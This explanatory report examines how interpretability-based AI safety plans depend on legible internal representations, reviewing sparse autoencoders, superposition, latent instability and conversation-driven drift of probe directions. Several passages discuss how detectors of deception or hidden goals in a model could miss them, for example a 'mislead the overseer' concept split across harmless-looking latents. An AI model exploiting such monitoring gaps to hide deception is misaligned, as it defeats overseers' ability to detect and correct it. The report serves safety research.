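# How Much Interpretability-Based Safety Plans Depend on Legible Internal Representations

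## What legibility means and how a plan can depend on it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, whereas most testing examines only its outputs. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets billions of numerical weights that nobody can read the way an engineer reads source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

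Many plans for making AI systems safe rely on closing part of this gap. An auditor might search a model for hidden goals before its release, or an operator might watch its internal state for signs of deception while it works. These plans differ widely in how much order, or legibility, they need inside the model. The most demanding need a complete catalogue of what the model represents, while the least demanding need only a measurable difference between ordinary and unusual processing. Legibility has several parts, and a model can have some without the others.

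### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A feature is a property or variable that the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any. While writing, they thought of a feature as any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, where a neuron is a single entry in the list.

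Real networks rarely have one neuron per feature. In a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they look for features along directions instead, a direction being a line through activation space that may run at any angle to the individual neurons. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If each feature *i* has a direction $W_i$ and a strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum

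$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

Researchers read a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. They strengthen the feature by adding more of its direction to the activation.

### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions can represent two features without interference if their directions are at right angles. It can also represent a third, but then the features interfere with each other. For example, the three directions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: $W_1 = (1, 0)$, $W_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $W_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Projecting any one of them onto another gives −0.5, so a feature reads as 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on the other two. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference.

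| True strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Activation | Projections | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read correctly, while two active features are each read at half strength. In the third row, two features active at half strength don't appear in the reading. In the last row, all three features cancel, so the activation is the same as when none is active. The scheme works because features that are rarely active seldom coincide. If each feature is active one time in twenty, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.7 per cent of cases.

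A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition by training small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When all the features were active most of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the network stored more of them despite the interference. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, in which each feature occupies two thirds of a dimension by the paper's measure.

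How far this carries over to large models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition occurs, because they can also form without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, none of them in superposition, in which the network predicts better if the neuron responds to two features (a loss of about 0.7) than if it responds to one (about 0.8).

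The triangle also shows that features can be stored linearly even when a simple projection cannot read them accurately. In the second row, projection returned 0.5 and 0.5 where the truth was 1 and 1. A method that does more computation could search for the smallest set of non-negative strengths that reproduces the point (0.5, 0.87), and it would find exactly 1, 1, 0. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where features are stored linearly, from linear accessibility, where simple projections can also read them accurately, and calculates how many dimensions accessibility requires. Suppose a layer must hold *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. With a non-linear reader, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If simple projections must recover every feature to within a fixed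 error, the layer needs roughly *k*² log *m* dimensions. Either way, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer of a few thousand numbers might hold a very large number of features.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for taking such an inventory is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. Lightly simplified, their SAE has three parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *z*, with one entry per dictionary direction:

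$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + c)$$

ReLU is the rule from the table that sets negative values to zero, $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, and *b* and *c* are constant offsets. All of them come out of training. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code, with a learned direction $d_i$ for each entry:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts everything so as to make the following loss small:

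$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the code, and the number λ sets how heavily. When several codes reconstruct the same activation, the second term favours the one with the smallest total size. In the triangle, the activation (1, 0) could come from feature 1 at strength 1, for a total of 1, or from the three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The penalty favours the first. A count of non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, it gives training no slope to follow. They also explain that the directions $d_i$ usually have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower its penalty by shrinking every entry in the code and lengthening the directions to match, without becoming any sparser.

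Each part of a sparse autoencoder relies on an assumption. The decoder can only add up scaled directions, which assumes that the model's representations are linear. The encoder is a single step, which assumes that one weighted sum and a threshold are enough to tell whether a feature is present. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose such a simple encoder because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot use. The sparsity term assumes that few features are active at a time. The reconstruction term gives the most weight to whatever changes the activations most in the researchers' data, which may not be what matters most for safety.

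SAEs find directions that people can describe, which is quite a striking empirical result, but the training loss has no term for human meaning and does not enforce this. It is therefore best to use "feature" for something in the model and "latent" for an entry in the SAE's dictionary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) criticizes safety research for using "feature" for both, and notes that SAE latents may omit features, split into smaller pieces, or fail to reflect how the model actually computes.

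### Five properties that come apart

Legibility in the full sense would mean that a model's representations are linear, sparse, stable, covered by the tool and nameable by people.

A representation is linear when one fixed direction carries the feature and the position along it gives the strength. The days of the week are easy to name, but some language models arrange them in a circle, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Whether the circle is evidence against linearity is disputed, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that similar rings, such as the ordered months, can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional, linear features. Finding a linear representation also depends on which feature researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained probes (simple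 classifiers that look for one concept in the activations) to recover the board from a network that had learned to play Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The first result alone would have suggested that the network did not represent the board linearly.

Sparsity means that only a few of a model's many features are active on any one token. An SAE can have a sparse code and still describe the model wrongly. In a personal essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with six directions, three for colour and three for shape. Each object activates two of them. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "blue circle", with only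 one active at a time. This code is sparser and every latent has a clear name, but the model does not represent the objects that way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for every data point, which explains nothing.

Stability means that a direction or latent keeps its meaning across contexts, training runs of the tool and versions of the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found some encouraging evidence. They trained SAEs only on text activations from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, but the latents also responded to images of the same things. A latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of the subject and to flawed code. Templeton and colleagues called these observations very preliminary and warned against inferring much about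 safety from them. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers or languages, so a feature may be linear in each place without having a single direction across them. SAEs trained from different random seeds can also learn different latents.

Coverage is the share of what the model represents that the tool captures. It depends on the tool as much as on the model, and the tool's training data can determine it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs trained only on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs whose training data included text in chat format did. This gap matters for auditing because a safety check would look for concepts like refusal.

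The last property, nameability, holds when a person can say what activates a representation and what the model does with it. Smith gives a loop counter as an example of a representation that lacks this property. A model that repeats an internal procedure several times might keep the count along a clean direction, and an SAE might have a latent for it. A researcher who collected the texts that activate this latent would probably find nothing in common among them, because the count refers to a step in the computation rather than to anything in the text.

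### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store features as directions. Smith distinguishes a weak version, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority are. He regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about whether nonlinear ones exist. Lee and colleagues point out that the strong version can be refuted, and the circles and other curved representations in their survey count against it. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict the claim that some features are linear. They conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A result about last year's model therefore may not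 hold for this year's.

Smith distinguishes a third assumption, monosemanticity, which is that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. This does not follow from the strong hypothesis, because a network could compute entirely with directions even if many of them meant nothing to us. A large enough catalogue of directions completely describes the model only if both the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity hold.

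Smith raises a deeper objection in the same essay, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can behave in a regular way without representing the rule anywhere. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a long search through possible continuations came out better, there may be no internal variable that contains this reason. Bacteria pursue reproduction without representing it as a goal. If a model's deceptive tendency were of this kind, a catalogue of the model's features would have no entry for it, even if every feature were linear, sparse, stable, covered and nameable. The objection does not weaken evidence that somebody has already found. Smith says that searching for explicit representations may work perfectly well for finding examples of worrying behaviour, and he directs his doubts at exhaustive guarantees.

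### Three kinds of claim

His contrast between examples and guarantees applies to safety plans generally. A plan based on reading a model's internals makes one of three kinds of claim, and each requires something different of the model.

The claim that a model contains nothing dangerous is about everything in the model, so supporting it requires coverage of the whole model. Elhage and colleagues had such claims in mind when they hoped for a "universal quantifier" over a network's features, a way to make statements that hold for all of them. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) observes that laws and policies increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and argues that good test results cannot bound the chance that something is latent in the model. That is a reason to examine the model's internals, but it does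 not make them easier to cover.

Showing that a model contains something dangerous requires much less legibility than showing that it doesn't. One legible trace that an investigator can follow up is enough. A tool that captures a tenth of the model's features may capture the one that reveals a hidden goal, and the investigator can then test the finding by other means, such as strengthening the feature and watching what the model does. Missing other features does not weaken a confirmed discovery.

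"This case looks wrong" is a claim about a single output or moment of processing. It requires a separable signal, meaning a measurement that tends to differ between good and bad cases. Nobody has to know what the measurement means, but there must be a sound set of normal cases for comparison.

The usual score for a detector of this last kind is the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to rank good cases above bad ones.

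Even if a detector has a high AUROC, how much weight an alarm deserves depends on how rare bad cases are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of good ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. Among a million cases, it raises about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are genuine, so an alarm is only a reason to look closer. The absence of an alarm is still useful evidence. Only ten of the roughly 990,000 cases the detector passes are bad, so the risk in a passed case falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. Another detector could have reliable alarms, while its lack of an alarm means almost nothing. Any plan that relies on a detector therefore needs to judge separately how much to trust an alarm and how much to trust the absence of one.

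Partial legibility can hurt a plan in two ways. The plan degrades gracefully if it loses assurance in rough proportion to what is missing. It fails outright if its conclusion loses support as soon as any of the necessary legibility is missing. The claim that nothing dangerous is present, taken literally, fails outright because a single uncatalogued feature could be dangerous.

One can soften the claim into a probability. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that a model contains a dangerous feature, and let *c* be the chance that the tool would find it if it were there. If the search comes back empty, and the tool never mistakes a harmless feature for a dangerous one, the remaining chance is

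$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

Let *c* be the chance that a search finds a dangerous feature if the model has one. If the initial probability of such a feature is 10 per cent, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 1.1 per cent when *c* is 0.9 and about 5.3 per cent when *c* is 0.5. The assurance from an empty search would therefore weaken gradually as *c* fell, if *c* were known. But nobody knows *c*, and a tool's average coverage can be a poor guide to its chance of finding one particular feature. For example, the SAEs without a refusal latent may still have captured a good deal of ordinary text.

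So it also matters whether researchers can measure how far a plan's tools fall short. They can test a probe for one concept on held-out labelled examples to get an error rate. That rate applies to similar cases, but it may not hold under distribution shift, when the cases on which a tool is used differ from those on which it was built. For an SAE, researchers can measure the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. This error reveals gaps only on the data they sample. If a feature stays inactive throughout the sample because the situation that triggers it never comes up, it adds nothing to the error, and training does not push the SAE to learn a latent for it.

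## How legible current models turn out to be

An SAE's reconstruction error measures how much of the sampled activations its sparse, linear features fail to capture, and researchers can break this error into parts to find out what causes it. Most of the results below come from open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a few come from Anthropic's Claude models.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

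Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs that other groups had published for two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, then whenever that feature is active, the SAE's error contains the feature's direction scaled by its strength. Projection can estimate the strength from the activation, so a fixed linear map (one matrix that multiplies the activation) can predict this part of the error. They recorded about 247,000 activations, fitted the best linear map for each SAE on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half is a fair summary. They called the remainder nonlinear error.

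They then compared SAEs with larger and larger dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, holding the number of active latents per token at about 60. The linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. They extended both trends to divide the error into three components. The first comes from absent features, which a larger dictionary would pick up. The second is predictable from the activation but would persist even in a very large dictionary, perhaps because some regions of activation space are hard to describe sparsely. The third is the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The division depends on extrapolation, and in layers nearer the beginning and end of the models, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat with dictionary size.

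A poor encoder could be responsible for the nonlinear error, since an SAE's encoder takes only one step. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced it with an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These gaps are modest, so the nonlinear error probably contains some ordinary structure. Restoring the nonlinear error also improved the model's next-token prediction roughly in proportion to the error's size.

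"Nonlinear" here describes how the error relates to the activation, so finding nonlinear error is not the same as finding nonlinear features. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents has to drop weak features, and dropping those below a cut-off is a nonlinear operation even if every feature is a direction. The results partly fit this explanation, since Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with more active latents.

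The same paper contains one of the better arguments that activations are mostly linear. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength, its squared length is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of the active features, which a linear map can compute. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map predicted the squared length of real activations almost perfectly, and did clearly worse on the nonlinear error. The test is indirect, but there would be little reason to expect this result if the activations consisted largely of curved or tangled structure.

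The SAE's training data also affects the result. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical text, about 195,000 exam and research questions with their answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose ones, and the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That goes further than the measurement supports, because an SAE can reconstruct activations on medical text well on average and still miss a rare medical feature. The approach also requires choosing a domain, so a safety auditor would have to know in advance which situations activate the dangerous feature.

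### Features that need several dimensions

Some representations are orderly without being single directions. The standard example is the ring that represents the days of the week. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the Mistral and Llama families of language models. Kantamneni (2025) found in an MIT thesis, *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, that mid-sized language models represent numbers as helices, or coils. A helix combines a straight line, where position increases with the number, and a circle, where position repeats at a fixed interval.

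The models add by manipulating these helices, using what Kantamneni calls a "Clock" algorithm. As a simplified example, suppose a circle has ten positions, 36 degrees apart, and keeps track of the last digit. Then 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is position 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni checked this account by changing the activations and observing the effect on the model's behaviour. This is a strong result for legibility because it covers both the representation and the calculation that uses it. But finding the helix took a researcher who suspected one, and an SAE has no single entry that corresponds to a helix.

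A ring of weekdays illustrates why. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, can rebuild it with one latent active at a time. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can also rebuild it, starting from any angle, because any point in the plane is a sum of two neighbouring directions with non-negative strengths. All these dictionaries rebuild the ring perfectly, but none of them shows that Monday follows Sunday. A person who reads the latents one at a time would see separate days or odd mixtures of them.

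There is less evidence of representations that resist any linear description. Engels and colleagues cite a study in which recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models, learned "onion-like" features that do not lie in any linear subspace (a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane). Because the networks were trained on synthetic tasks, the study shows that training can produce such features, but not how often it does so in a language model.

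### Two dictionaries from the same activations

If several dictionaries can describe the same ring equally well, the choice among them may depend on chance. SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

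Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their entries. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Activations have so many dimensions that unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 indicates a real resemblance.

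SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents across random seeds. SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the latents without a partner are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted when the latent would be active. The closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but a single training run evidently misses some interpretable features that another run finds.

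The overlap between two runs was larger for SAEs with the ReLU encoder and size penalty described in the previous section than for the newer TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest entries of the code and set the others to zero. Longer training raised the overlap. Wider dictionaries and more active latents lowered it, which led Paulo and Belrose to conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

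Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same problem one latent at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2, a small, older language model. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs), and about 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent). These latents look more stable than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the model and the dictionary are smaller, and the test compares only decoder directions.

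They also compared types of SAE on the same layer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs train one dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with size penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
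| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU design is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations least accurately. With more training, the unstable fraction for TopK levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Stable latents carry most of the signal. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of latents and found that removing stable ones damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Unstable latents responded mainly to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, against 11 per cent for stable latents.

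A control used SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, which had learned nothing. These SAEs had few stable latents, although some latents still received high scores for their automatic descriptions. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned, and reappearance across seeds is better. The large stable core in the trained model is one of the strongest results in favour of legibility.

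The finding that unstable latents matter little is more reassuring for science than for safety. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the latents' effect on average reconstruction and average prediction over ordinary text, and a feature that is rarely active barely affects these averages. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and a dangerous feature would plausibly be rare too.

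### What a recovered subspace is worth

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions of unstable latents changed across seeds, but the region they jointly spanned in one SAE closely approximated the region they spanned in the others. This region had an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's total, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. Some overlap is to be expected between regions this large.

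To test whether a crowded region could cause instability, they built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly every time, but latents for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All the SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently.

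The triangle from the previous section helps explain why this can tell a reader so little. Its three features point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A dictionary with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees spans the same plane and can rebuild every activation exactly, but its latents don't match the features. When feature 1 is active alone, two latents are active. When features 1 and 2 are active together, only the latent at 60 degrees is active. Somebody who studied that latent would describe a combination of features, and would find no latent for either feature on its own. In the triangle, the sparsity penalty would rule out this dictionary as long as features usually occurred alone. With twenty features in one plane, and often more than one active, the penalty does much less to steer training toward the right dictionary.

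An operator who knows the subspace can still measure how much of an activation lies inside it, notice when that amount is unusual, or delete the subspace and watch what changes. But if one of the twenty features marked an intention to deceive and the other nineteen marked punctuation, measuring the subspace would not show which one was active. Knowing the subspace may therefore be enough for a safety plan that needs only a measurable difference, but it is of little use to one that needs names for individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial example shows a possible mechanism and does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

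Choosing among latents can also reduce instability. The same researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the original size from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. It is more reproducible, but the method requires several training runs and favours features that every run finds.

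### No canonical set of units

A sparse autoencoder's latents depend on the size of its dictionary as well as on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. They devised separate tests for completeness and atomicity.

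The completeness test, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, Leask and colleagues call it novel, because it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

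By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were novel compared with an SAE of half the size. One responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents, and each kind of step improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. Larger ones fill some gaps, but even very large dictionaries lack features that the model demonstrably has.

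Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had merged them. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into sport, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others.

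To check that these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave another language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

This is evidence for the worry that Lewis Smith raised with his thought experiment about coloured shapes. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein, so the model could have a feature for him whose direction merely overlaps with those of related concepts. Leask and colleagues do not claim that canonical units are impossible, and they studied only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, without very large SAEs.

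They advise choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. Whether a model "has a latent for X" depends on that size, since Einstein is one entry in a large dictionary and a combination of entries in a small one. An auditor who searched a small dictionary for a latent meaning "mislead the overseer" could find none, even if three harmless-looking latents carried that meaning when active together. The practical benefit of SAEs is also uncertain. Kantamneni found that they sometimes, but not consistently, beat simpler methods at detecting chosen concepts.

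### Directions that change during a conversation

The studies so far test whether a direction exists and whether a tool can find it again. A direction can pass both tests and still change its meaning while the model is running. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested for this in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with each answer already filled in. Then they recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and fitted a linear classifier to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which gave them a "factuality" direction. Their margin score is the sum, over all questions, of the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's, so a negative margin means that the direction scores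 incorrect answers higher overall.

After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few example exchanges gave inverted answers, the factuality direction reversed, so that incorrect answers scored as factual and correct ones as non-factual. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Perhaps the factuality direction had represented the answer that the model was expected to give, rather than truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to work in both settings.

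The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a model discussed its own consciousness. In another, a model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers replayed the scripts as though it had. By the end, the direction gave reversed results on questions about the conversation's topic, but it remained roughly as accurate as before on general science questions. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

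The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy on general facts was 99 per cent with no conversation and 95 per cent after either conversation. On questions about chakras it fell from 78 per cent to zero, and on questions about consciousness from 86 to 36 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. It hardly moved after a plainly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun.

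An operator checking whether the direction still worked would naturally test it on general questions, and it would pass, because it failed only on the subject where the conversation had changed the model's behaviour. A conversation that led a model towards deception might make a reading of deception fail in the same way. SAEs face a related problem, because interpreting them usually assumes that a latent means the same thing from the first token to the last.

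The study covers few conversations and few concepts. It reads the activation after an answer is in place, so it does not show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers. Asking the question may also change the representation. In a separate experiment, though, Lampinen and colleagues added directions to the activation before the model answered, and the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

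### The part of a model that is easier to read

These shortfalls all concern a model's activations as a whole, and some of the content may be much more legible than the rest. The strongest evidence of this comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even when it does not do so. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the article introducing the paper, Anthropic draws a comparison with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their posture.

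Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. A small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ passes through the remaining layers and changes the activation $h_{\text{final}}$ at the last one. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists how much each number in the final activation shifts for a small shift in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, over positions in the text, and over the current and later tokens that the change could affect:

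$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging in $J_\ell$ separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the use of a word in one particular sentence. Each word also has a direction in the layer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically 25 or fewer.

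In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

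The J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at any layer, yet it has much of the influence on reasoning. For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the researchers used a separate method to find the direction representing the intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the model's answer as intended on 61 per cent of questions, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

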